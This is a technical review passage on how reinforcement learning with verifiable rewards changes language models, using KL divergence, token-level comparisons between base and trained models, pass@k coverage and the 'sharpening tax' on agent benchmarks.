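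The theory behind the claim uses the minimum described above. Sampling answers from a model and keeping only the correct ones gives the closest distribution to the original that always succeeds. Its reverse KL from the original is −ln z, or 2.12 nats when the base success rate z is 12 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues show that each policy-gradient step moves the model towards such a filtered version of itself. Under idealised conditions, repeated steps lead to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, among the successful policies the model can represent. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet these conditions.

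This supports a narrower conclusion than the name suggests. The language models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments measured distance from that checkpoint, not from a pretrained base model. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting. The two nearly agreed in the digit task, but they can differ, as the narrowed model in the table shows. Finally, the nearest successful policy may be far from the starting model. If the starting model succeeds once in a thousand tries, the closest policy that always succeeds is 6.9 nats away.

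Closeness on one task does not guarantee closeness on others, either. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that keeping KL low on the current task prevents forgetting only if that task's data are similar enough to the old data. Khan and colleagues measure KL on the held-out prompts themselves and prove that the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of √(2 · KL). If KL is 0.5 nats on every prompt, this bound equals 1, the full range of the score, so it no longer limits the change. A standard, tighter version, which uses √(KL/2), reaches 1 at 2 nats.

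### Long runs without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models for one pass through the data. Many RLVR runs last much longer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), for example, uses about 20 passes. It also sets the KL coefficient to zero, on the grounds that the KL penalty can be harmful when the reward is exact.

In the idealised theory, a longer run should do no harm, because extra steps only bring the model closer to the same nearest solution. This holds only if the errors made at each step add up to a finite total. Real updates use limited samples and keep adding noise, and without a penalty, the objective does not reverse changes in wording that leave the reward unchanged.

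Reports from training runs also suggest that on-policy sampling alone doesn't always keep a model near its starting point, though they mostly concern stability and don't measure excess KL. *Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write code for graphics processors, began to produce nonsensical and repetitive text. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 made the reward level off, so its developers instead limited the size of the updates more aggressively, which worked. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this.

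*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trained a model for an unusually long time, kept the KL penalty. As training went on, the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so the reference was occasionally replaced with a more recent copy of the model to let learning continue. As in the iterative version of GRPO, the logged KL then measures only the change since the last reset. If a behaviour rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent before a reset and from 3 to 50 per cent after it, the reverse KLs of the two stages are 0.07 and 1.08 nats. Their sum is 1.15 nats, but the reverse KL from the original model is 2.76.

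A KL penalty does not necessarily preserve the variety of a model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001 was about as accurate on a single attempt as one trained without the penalty, but solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts. This is possible because, under reverse KL, dropping a common strategy adds little to the penalty as long as the model keeps using another common one.

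The evidence therefore supports RL's Razor well as a comparison with SFT in fairly short runs, but much less well as a prediction about long ones. *DAPO*'s claim that models diverge significantly when they learn long reasoning could be true without contradicting RL's Razor, because the task itself may require a large change. To separate the change the task requires from any excess, researchers would need to save checkpoints throughout a long run without a KL penalty, measure each one's KL from the original model, and subtract the minimum KL needed to reach its success rate. If the excess kept growing after accuracy had levelled off, the extra movement would not be improving accuracy.

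### Why one total hides what changed

Even an accurate KL from the right baseline cannot distinguish a change of format from a change of strategy, because KL depends only on how much probabilities changed, not on what the text means. For example, suppose the model that improved from 12 to 96 per cent now always puts its final answer in a box, which the base model did in 1 of every 100 correct solutions. If nothing else changed, this adds 0.96 · ln 100, or 4.42 nats, to the 1.87 required for the improvement, for a total of 6.29. The total would also be 6.29 nats if the format were unchanged but the trained model always used a method of proof that the base model used in 1 of every 100 correct solutions.

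Summing divergence over a long output can make a trivial change look larger than an important one. Shifting the odds between two synonyms from even to 57 to 43 adds about 0.01 nats. If the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens accumulates about 50 nats. By the best-of-n formula, reaching 50 nats would take around 10²² samples, yet the model might be solving every problem exactly as before. Dividing by length can instead hide an important change. A switch to a new strategy that adds 4.6 nats at one token averages less than 0.001 nats per token over the same trace, and could easily go unnoticed among the changes in synonym choice.

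Researchers can recover some of this information by labelling the answers. For example, they can sort samples from both models by format and calculate the KL between the two sets of label frequencies. The total KL equals this figure plus the average KL within each label, weighted by how often the trained model uses that label. They can then repeat the calculation with labels for solution strategy. Labelling the boxed answers would account for the 4.42 nats in the first case, and labelling the method of proof would account for it in the second. The results depend on choosing sensible labels, because a change in a strategy that nobody labelled is counted in the KL within labels and can't be identified from it.

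## Finding which tokens reinforcement learning changed

To find where reinforcement learning changed a model, researchers can compare its next-token distributions with the base model's at every position in the same text. In the mathematics models they have studied, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed a small share of positions, and it mostly promoted tokens that were already near the top of the base model's list. However, a long series of individually likely tokens can form an answer that the base model would almost never write. The token data alone therefore don't support some researchers' conclusion that RLVR only selects among solutions the base model already has.

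### Comparing two models on the same text

The researcher runs both models over an answer that one of them wrote and records their next-token distributions, as when estimating KL. The researcher then looks at the difference at each position separately instead of adding the differences up.

The next step is to score how much the two distributions differ at each position. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. This is the mean of each model's KL divergence from the average of the two distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and ln 2, or 0.69, when they have no possible tokens in common. Unlike KL, it doesn't depend on which model comes first, and its upper limit stops a few extreme positions from dominating an average.

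Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the JS divergence is 0.28. If the probabilities go from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is only 0.02, even though the most probable token has changed.

Researchers also rank the base model's possible tokens by probability and find where the trained model's most probable token falls. A rank of 2 means the token was the base model's second most probable. Ranks are easy to read but can mislead, because the second-ranked token might have a probability of 40 per cent or, where the base model gives nearly all the probability to the first, less than 0.1 per cent.

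### How few positions change

Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one with *DAPO* and one with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe based on GRPO. The trained models answered each problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 32 times. In these answers, the *DAPO* model had near-zero divergence from the base model at over 83 per cent of token positions, and the SimpleRL model did at over 98 per cent.

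These figures cover only the most probable tokens at each position, up to a combined probability of 70 per cent, because the researchers had generated the answers that way. This cutoff hides some changes. If a token's probability rises from 75 to 99 per cent, it is the only token kept in both distributions, so the measured divergence is zero. The researchers repeated the comparison on AIME 2025 with estimates of the full distributions, and the great majority of positions still showed almost no change.

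The changes were most concentrated near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end. Meng and colleagues link the early changes to the choice of approach and the late ones to formatting and stopping. Knowing which token appeared at a position did little to predict whether that position had changed. The token "the" was one of the most common at changed positions, yet nearly all its occurrences were at positions that had barely changed.

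Most of the tokens that training promoted already ranked high in the base model. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three over 80 per cent of the time under *DAPO* and over 90 per cent under SimpleRL. In around 30 per cent of cases, both models had the same top token, and training had changed only the probabilities. About 5 per cent of the trained model's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01 under *DAPO*, and almost none did under SimpleRL.

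Meng and colleagues acknowledge that these rare promotions may still matter for reasoning. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support in a companion paper, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *DAPO* but, whenever the model generated training answers, removed the least probable tokens, which together made up 5 per cent of the probability. Accuracy fell substantially. Rare tokens therefore seem important for learning, though this doesn't show how often the finished model relies on tokens that were rare in the base model.

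SFT changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found larger changes throughout its answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had found a similar contrast in Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same mathematics questions for both kinds of training. On MATH-500, the KL from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after SFT on answers from a larger Qwen model. The average shift in token rank was 0.98 after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after SFT.

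Both SFT runs imitated another model's answers, so they don't show that SFT on the base model's own answers would change as much. The average rank shift is also sensitive to outliers. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token that the base model ranked 10,000th would add about 10 to the average.

### Swapping tokens between models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions affect accuracy by having the two models write answers together. At each position, the base model picks the next token unless the JS divergence between the models exceeds a threshold, in which case the trained model picks it. Both models then continue from the resulting text. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, inserting the base model's choices into answers the trained model was otherwise writing.

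The table shows results on AIME 2024. It counts only swaps that changed the token, because the two models often pick the same token even where their distributions differ.

| Swap | Changed tokens per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base answers | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL answers | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
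| *DAPO* tokens into base answers | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into *DAPO* answers | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The *DAPO* change is about twice as large as the SimpleRL change when measured by share of tokens, but more than seven times as large when measured by number of tokens, because the *DAPO* answers are longer. When Meng and colleagues inserted *DAPO* tokens at random positions instead, accuracy rose much more slowly.

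The token counts understate how much the trained model contributes, because the program runs it at every position, even where it keeps the base model's token. With a low enough threshold, the combined system is also bound to behave like the trained model. Meng and colleagues prove that if the program swaps wherever the KL exceeds ε, the combined system's total KL from the trained model is at most ε times the average number of unswapped positions. It is therefore unsurprising that swapping at every divergent position restores the trained model's accuracy, and the more informative finding is that this took so few swaps.

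The researchers also limited the number of swaps and then let the main model finish alone. Accuracy rose gradually as they allowed more of the trained model's tokens into base answers, and even the first few helped. In the reverse test, it also fell gradually. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet the swaps changed how often the answers were right, so a reader can't reliably identify the important changes from the words alone.

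Huang and colleagues let the base model sample a token, then replaced it only if the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. With three pairs of models, replacing about 10 per cent of tokens was enough to match the trained model on AIME 2024. Choosing positions by divergence required more replacements, and choosing them by entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, required more still. Part of the advantage over divergence is probably that a rule based on divergence also replaces sampled tokens that the trained model would favour.

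### The case for selection without reinforcement learning

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) go further than Meng's group in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They argue that reinforcement learning selects among reasoning paths the base model already knows, and that a method using much less compute can do the same.

They studied four pairs of base and RL-trained models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each base model answered MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. At every position, the researchers looked up the token that the trained model would have written next. They called a position "reranked" if this token differed from the base model's top choice but was among its top five, and "shifted" if it was outside the top five. They report that training reranked 1.0 to 4.1 per cent of positions. At these positions, the trained model's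 token had an average rank of just over 2 in the base model's ranking, and the base model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times as high as at unchanged positions.

The paper's text reports no shifted positions in any pair (positions where the chosen token is outside the base model's top five), but its table gives 0.01 to 0.12 per cent. The highest figure comes from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would contain about one such token. These tokens therefore appear to be rare, but one could be enough to start a different solution.

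Akgül and colleagues then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement, continuing each time from the corrected text. Accuracy matched the trained model's exactly in all four pairs. Under greedy decoding, this result is almost guaranteed, because replacing every token on which the models disagree produces the answer the trained model would have written alone. The same would happen with any two models that share a vocabulary, however different their abilities. As a control, the researchers inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20, which did not help. This is a weak comparison, since many of those tokens would make little sense in context.

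Their entropy test is more informative because it could have failed. They inserted the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, whether or not the two models disagreed. This affected 1.2 to 8.3 per cent of tokens. These insertions matched the trained model's performance in one pair of models, came close in another and substantially improved on the base model in the other two. Uncertain positions therefore account for much of the gain in these models. Meng and colleagues found that *DAPO* also overrode confident predictions, so uncertain positions don't account for all of the changes in other models.

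The method that needs less compute, ReasonMaxxer, starts with 20 answers from the base model to each of 150 problems. It keeps 50 problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which leaves 1,000 answers. At high-entropy positions, training raises the probability of tokens from correct answers and lowers that of tokens from wrong ones. At other positions, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model. Training updates only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the network.

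ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.8 to 50.2 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent for SimpleRL. Akgül and colleagues put the cost at $4, against an estimated $200 for SimpleRL. With Qwen2.5-7B, ReasonMaxxer averaged 47.2 per cent across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0 for SimpleRL and 48.5 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, another RL-trained model.

Calling the method "RL-free" is debatable, because it samples the model's own answers, checks them and gives each an advantage calculated as in GRPO. But it does this once, on a fixed set of answers, instead of sampling again as the model improves. Its results are therefore better evidence that gains of this size don't require a long training loop than that they don't require rewards.

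The comparison also depends on how well the RL-trained models scored. On AIME 2024, Akgül and colleagues report 1.7 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter base model, 6.7 per cent for SimpleRL and 11.7 per cent for ReasonMaxxer. Meng and colleagues measured 8.2 per cent for the same base model, 25.5 per cent for SimpleRL and 44.8 per cent for *DAPO*, so the two groups evidently tested under different conditions. ReasonMaxxer may match the RL-trained models under Akgül's conditions, but Akgül and colleagues don't compare it with the *DAPO* model, which gained much more than SimpleRL in Meng's tests.

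### Text that the base model never writes

Akgül's token counts also depend on which model wrote the answers. The base model wrote them, so the comparison leaves out situations that only the trained model gets into. Suppose training teaches a model to start geometry problems by assigning coordinates, which the base model never does. The comparison may register a difference at the first few words, but it misses anything unusual that the trained model does after assigning the coordinates.

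Meng and Huan's groups avoid this problem by using the trained model's answers. Their counts can still understate a large change in behaviour, because a base model is very good at continuing whatever text it is given. Suppose a trained model switches to Portuguese halfway through an answer in English. The base model would almost never make that switch, so the divergence is large at the first Portuguese word. After a sentence or two, however, the base model also gives Portuguese words a high probability, so a hundred words of Portuguese might add only a few changed positions.

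The share of changed positions therefore measures how often the models disagree given the same preceding text, not how much of the answer results from those disagreements. Running the comparison on answers from both models would at least show whether the result depends on which model wrote the text.

### Plausible tokens and reachable paths

The whole answer may have been implausible under the base model even if every promoted token was plausible. Suppose an answer contains 38 important choices, the number of changed tokens in the SimpleRL test, and training raised the probability of each from 0.2 to 0.9. These probabilities are illustrative, but a token at 0.2 could easily be the base model's second choice.

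Raising the probability of one choice from 0.2 to 0.9 makes the path 4.5 times as likely, which adds ln 4.5, or about 1.50 nats, to its log-probability. If nothing else changes, the 38 choices together add about 57 nats. The trained model makes all 38 choices with probability 0.9³⁸, or about once in 55 answers. The base model does so with probability 0.2³⁸, or about 3 times in 10²⁷ answers, so even a trillion samples from it would almost certainly not include this path. With 280 such choices, as in the *DAPO* test, the difference would be about 421 nats.

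Token ranks can't show that the base model already "contains" a solution in any practical sense, because reinforcement learning could promote only tokens that the base model ranked second and still lead to answers that the base model would never produce in a feasible number of samples.

However, a strategy can be probable even if every path that follows it is improbable, because it can be written out in a vast number of ways and its probability is the sum of theirs. Almost any long answer is improbable word for word. If the base model writes 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each, the probability of that exact answer is about 1 in 10⁹⁷, even if the answer is ordinary.

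The 38 choices could therefore mean very different things:

- If each is a choice between "so" and "therefore", and both lead to the same method, the base model may use that method just as often as the trained model does.
- If only three of the choices determine the method, the base model uses it with probability 0.2³, or about once in 125 answers, and the trained model uses it 73 per cent of the time. This is sharpening.
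- If all 38 are necessary and one wrong choice ruins the solution, the method is out of the base model's practical reach.

The token probabilities are the same in every case, as are the 57 nats.

The swapping tests give some evidence against the last possibility as a general explanation. If all 38 choices were necessary, the base model would still have to make 19 of them correctly after half were inserted, and the probability of that is about 5 in 10¹⁴. Accuracy would hardly move until nearly all the swaps were in place. Instead, Meng and colleagues found that accuracy rose gradually, and that the base model gave the right answer 8 per cent of the time without any swaps. But these are averages over a competition with only 30 problems. On one or two of those problems, the trained model could still have depended on a long series of choices that the base model would never have made together.

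Researchers could check this separately for each problem. They would label the strategy in each answer, insert the trained model's choice at the first few divergent positions, and let the base model finish many times. Suppose they insert two tokens, each with a probability of 0.2 under the base model, and the base model then uses the strategy in half of its attempts. Without insertions, it must use the strategy at least 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2 per cent, of the time. If the strategy hardly ever appears until dozens of tokens are inserted, the base model may be unable to reach it alone, but it might still do so through a different sequence of tokens. Ruling that out would require many samples from the base model without insertions.

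## Testing coverage with pass@k

The most direct way to test whether a base model can already solve a problem is to let it try many times. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Averaging pass@k over a benchmark gives coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In most published comparisons, reinforcement learning raises the success rate on a single attempt, but the starting model catches up with or overtakes the trained one when both get hundreds or thousands of attempts. This is good evidence that training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but much weaker evidence about whether the model still solves them as people do.

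### Estimating pass@k

A researcher could draw exactly k answers to a problem and note whether any is correct, but a single yes or no is a noisy result. The usual method is to draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The estimate is unbiased because every set of five is a fair sample. A shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 20 per cent into 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which gives 0.67, but this method's estimates are too low on average.

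The estimate is least reliable when k equals n. Each problem then scores 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky answer can change the score from 0 to 1. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k they plotted, usually 128, 256 or 1,024, which makes the right-hand ends of their curves the noisiest.

### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 0.02 to 0.45. With 128 attempts, the base model solves each problem with probability 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, so its pass@128 is 0.92. The trained model's pass@128 is only 0.50, because it almost always solves the first problem but never the second. The base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's near k = 35.

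The curves would also cross if the trained model still solved the harder problem once in a thousand attempts, because its pass@128 would be 0.56, far below the base model's. Lost coverage can therefore mean that a solution has become rarer rather than disappeared.

Ideal sharpening would not reduce coverage. In the exact solution of the regularised objective, every correct answer to a question becomes more probable by the same factor, and Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k then cannot fall for any k. When coverage falls, it is a side effect of real training, which updates one network from limited samples, so an update that helps with one problem can reduce success on another.

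### The comparison that started the debate

Yue's group compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each with a version trained directly from it with RLVR. The mathematics problems came from six benchmarks, ranging from the school exercises in GSM8K to the AIME 2024 competition. The group also tested coding and visual reasoning, although the starting models for those tasks had already been through instruction tuning or distillation. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples.

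The trained models led on single attempts, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also list which of the 30 AIME 2024 problems one 7-billion-parameter pair solved. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a range of about 50 coding problems, a trained model failed four that its base model solved and solved one that its base model did not.

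The group's own training runs had a milder effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with each of six reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested the models on 821 others. The base model's pass@1 was 10.2 per cent, and the trained models' ranged from 23.8 to 28.1. Coverage at 256 attempts changed little, from 69.1 per cent for the base model to between 67.0 and 69.7 for the trained models. Three of the six trained models solved one to five more problems than the base model. The paper's abstract is therefore too general in claiming that base models achieve higher coverage at large k.

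Longer training made the narrowing clearer. With GRPO, pass@256 on the same test problems fell from 68.3 per cent after 150 steps to 63.9 per cent after 450, while pass@1 rose only from 25.1 to 28.3 per cent. When Wu and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, its pass@256 on olympiad problems also fell, from 88.0 to 79.7 per cent over 300 steps.

Distillation had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new reasoning patterns, whereas current RLVR cannot. The result also shows that pass@k can detect wider coverage and does not always favour base models. But R1 had itself learned through reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model, so comparing distillation with RLVR on a small model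 does not show where R1's reasoning patterns came from.

The paper's strongest claim is that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. To test this, the group measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A low value means the model predicts the text well. They picked two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 answers to each from a base model and 16 from its trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers matched the lower part of its range on its own answers.

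Two problems are too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so, like a KL divided by length, it can change very little even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. If the base model gives three tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a thousand each, the answer is a billion times less likely than if the model had been certain of those tokens, but its perplexity is only 2 per cent higher.

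### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and repeated sampling makes this more likely to happen at least once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing explained the correct answers by reading solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, the group first removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, then found sound solutions to five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's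 rare successes in these checks, though the AIME check covered only six clear cases per model. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where a guess would have to pass every unit test.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning is also accurate and complete. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its *DAPO*-trained version on five mathematics benchmarks. A smaller model, distilled from a later version of R1, judged each reasoning trace several times.

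On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model under ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model kept a clear lead up to 1,024 attempts. The new measure made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model also soon found properly reasoned solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The evidence for CoT-Pass@K therefore comes mainly from two competitions with 60 problems in total.

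The two groups' findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. Both groups count a problem as solved if at least one attempt has both sound reasoning and the right answer. But Yue's manual checks on AIME covered only a few problems, and the trained model they examined was weaker, with 7 billion parameters.

The automatic judge may also favour the trained model. Wu and colleagues found that the *DAPO* model's answers averaged 4,989 tokens, compared with 1,426 for its base model. A judge that requires complete reasoning may reject a short solution that a mathematician would accept. Wen and colleagues checked some judgments by hand and combined repeated judgments under three voting rules. Repetition reduces random errors, but it would not remove a consistent bias towards longer solutions.

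Wen's group also gives a reason to expect that a reward that checks only answers will improve reasoning. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's traces are sound, and sound traces reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed ones 10 per cent. The average reward is then 0.26, and GRPO gives sound traces an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning overall. It still reinforces each flawed trace that happens to end in the right answer. In the group's own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

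### Counting gains and losses

Average coverage can stay the same while a model starts solving some questions and stops solving others. In the October 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues therefore compare the starting and trained models question by question. They count the questions solved by both models, by only the trained model, by only the starting model, and by neither. A model solves a question if it gives at least one accepted answer within the sampling budget, which was 256 attempts for the OLMo model below and between 1,024 and 8,192 for the others.

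| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Like ProRL, they all started from a distilled or fine-tuned model, so the counts cover only the reinforcement-learning stage.

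Chance accounts for some of the changes. If two models each solve a question once in 2,048 attempts on average, and each is given 2,048 attempts, the probability that exactly one of them solves it is 47 per cent. Such noise produces gains as often as losses. A fair coin would practically never split ProRL's 223 changes as unevenly as 48 to 175. A coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Phi's 16 to 23 about one time in three, and one at least as uneven as OLMo's 83 to 104 about one time in seven. The evidence of a net loss is therefore strong for ProRL and Skywork but weak for Phi and OLMo. Testing the starting model twice and comparing the results would show how many changes to expect from chance alone.

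The raw counts are also skewed towards losses because the starting models already solved most of the questions. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841. Training lost 175 of the solved questions (6.8 per cent) and gained 48 of the unsolved ones (5.7 per cent). On mathematics alone, it lost 4.4 per cent of the solved questions and gained 6.6 per cent of the unsolved ones. The skew is worst on saturated benchmarks. ProRL's starting model solved every AMC 2023 question within 8,192 attempts, so the trained model could only tie or do worse, and on MATH-500 it left just two questions to gain. The raw counts show that total coverage fell, but they do not show that training is poor at reaching new problems. The 48 gains are part of the evidence that training can reach them.

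### Attempts that all fail

The apparent effect of training depends on the number of attempts. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's starting model solved 12 per cent at the first attempt and ProRL solved 96 per cent. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. On a set of dice problems, the starting model solved 32 per cent within 128 attempts, 54 per cent within 2,048 and all of them within 8,192. ProRL solved them all within 32. A researcher who stopped at 128 attempts would have concluded that training had given the model the ability to solve the other 68 per cent.

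On other tasks, ProRL fell behind the starting model when both had more attempts. On a puzzle that involves counting the legs of a list of animals, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the starting model scored 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40 per cent and ProRL 30 per cent.

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have a success rate above zero, but the failures put an upper limit on that rate. If the rate is s, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − s)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when s is about 3/n, so after n failures a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. The limit is 2.3 per cent for 128 attempts and about one success in 2,700 for 8,192 attempts. The base model in the two-problem example, which succeeds 2 per cent of the time, would fail all 128 attempts on a given problem about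 one time in thirteen.

A problem counted as lost may still be solvable by the trained model at a rate too low for the test to detect, and a problem counted as gained may already have been solvable by the starting model at a similarly low rate. Showing that a model succeeds less than once in a million attempts would take about three million failures on each problem.

Larger budgets also make checking errors matter more. If a checker wrongly accepts one answer in 10,000, a model that never solves a problem still has a 56 per cent chance of appearing to solve it within 8,192 attempts. Wrong rejections affect the result too. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's starting model often gave correct answers in a format the checking program rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters. They changed the prompts and the program to accept these variants before counting successes.

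### Decoding temperature

Yue's and Wu's groups both sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes rare choices rarer and can exaggerate a loss of coverage. Suppose a problem requires an unusual opening word, to which the base model gives a probability of 10 per cent and the trained model 2 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the trained model has a 92 per cent chance of using that word at least once in 128 attempts. At 0.6, the word's probability on each attempt drops to 0.15 per cent, and the chance over 128 attempts falls to 18 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the base model at the same temperature.

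Both groups also set top-p to 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 per cent and discards the rest. At a temperature of 0.6, this would stop both models in the example from sampling the unusual word, so neither would ever solve the problem. A model may therefore fail a problem because of the sampling settings, even if it could solve it under different ones.

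Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as random as the base model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC 2023. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Reduced randomness also can't explain ProRL's losses, because Wu and colleagues found that its average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats. Its final answers still became more alike, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66. Temperature accounts for part of the narrowing in some models, so a careful comparison would plot each model's coverage at several temperatures.

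### Newer models and agents

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, which are common in pretraining data. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents, which use tools over several steps. Base models have seen less text showing this kind of tool use, and the benchmarks check intermediate actions as well as the outcome, which makes lucky successes less likely. The study covers 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 128 attempts per task.

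Base models often fail at such tasks because they don't write tool commands in the expected format. Oh and colleagues gave the models a simple system prompt and used a more tolerant program to read the commands. This raised the average pass@32 of eight base models on a tool-call benchmark from 15 to 49 per cent.

With this help, base models overtook their post-trained versions in most settings. On WebShop, which simulates online shopping, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma base model completed over 85 per cent of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56 per cent for the post-trained model. The post-trained model was much more consistent, completing 26 per cent of tasks on every attempt, while the base model completed none every time. Larger base models tended to overtake in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the smallest Gemma base model still trailed its post-trained version after 128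 attempts, while the 31-billion-parameter one overtook at about three attempts.

These comparisons cover all of post-training, and the developers have not fully disclosed what that included. The researchers used their added prompt only with the base models, because it made the post-trained models perform worse. They also switched off the extended reasoning mode in models that had one, so the headline results don't show the best the post-trained models can do.

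Oh's group summarises the curves in a measure it calls the sharpening tax. For each model, it first calculates how much additional attempts help:

S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / ((K − 1)(1 − pass@1))

The sum runs over k from 1 to K − 1. The tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

The tax can be positive even when coverage rises. Suppose a base model solves every task 2 per cent of the time and training raises this to 50 per cent. Coverage at 128 attempts rises from 92 to nearly 100 per cent, but S falls from 0.29 to 0.02 because the trained model usually succeeds within a few attempts. The tax is therefore 0.27, although coverage rose on every task. Reports of the tax should include pass@128, which shows directly whether coverage fell.

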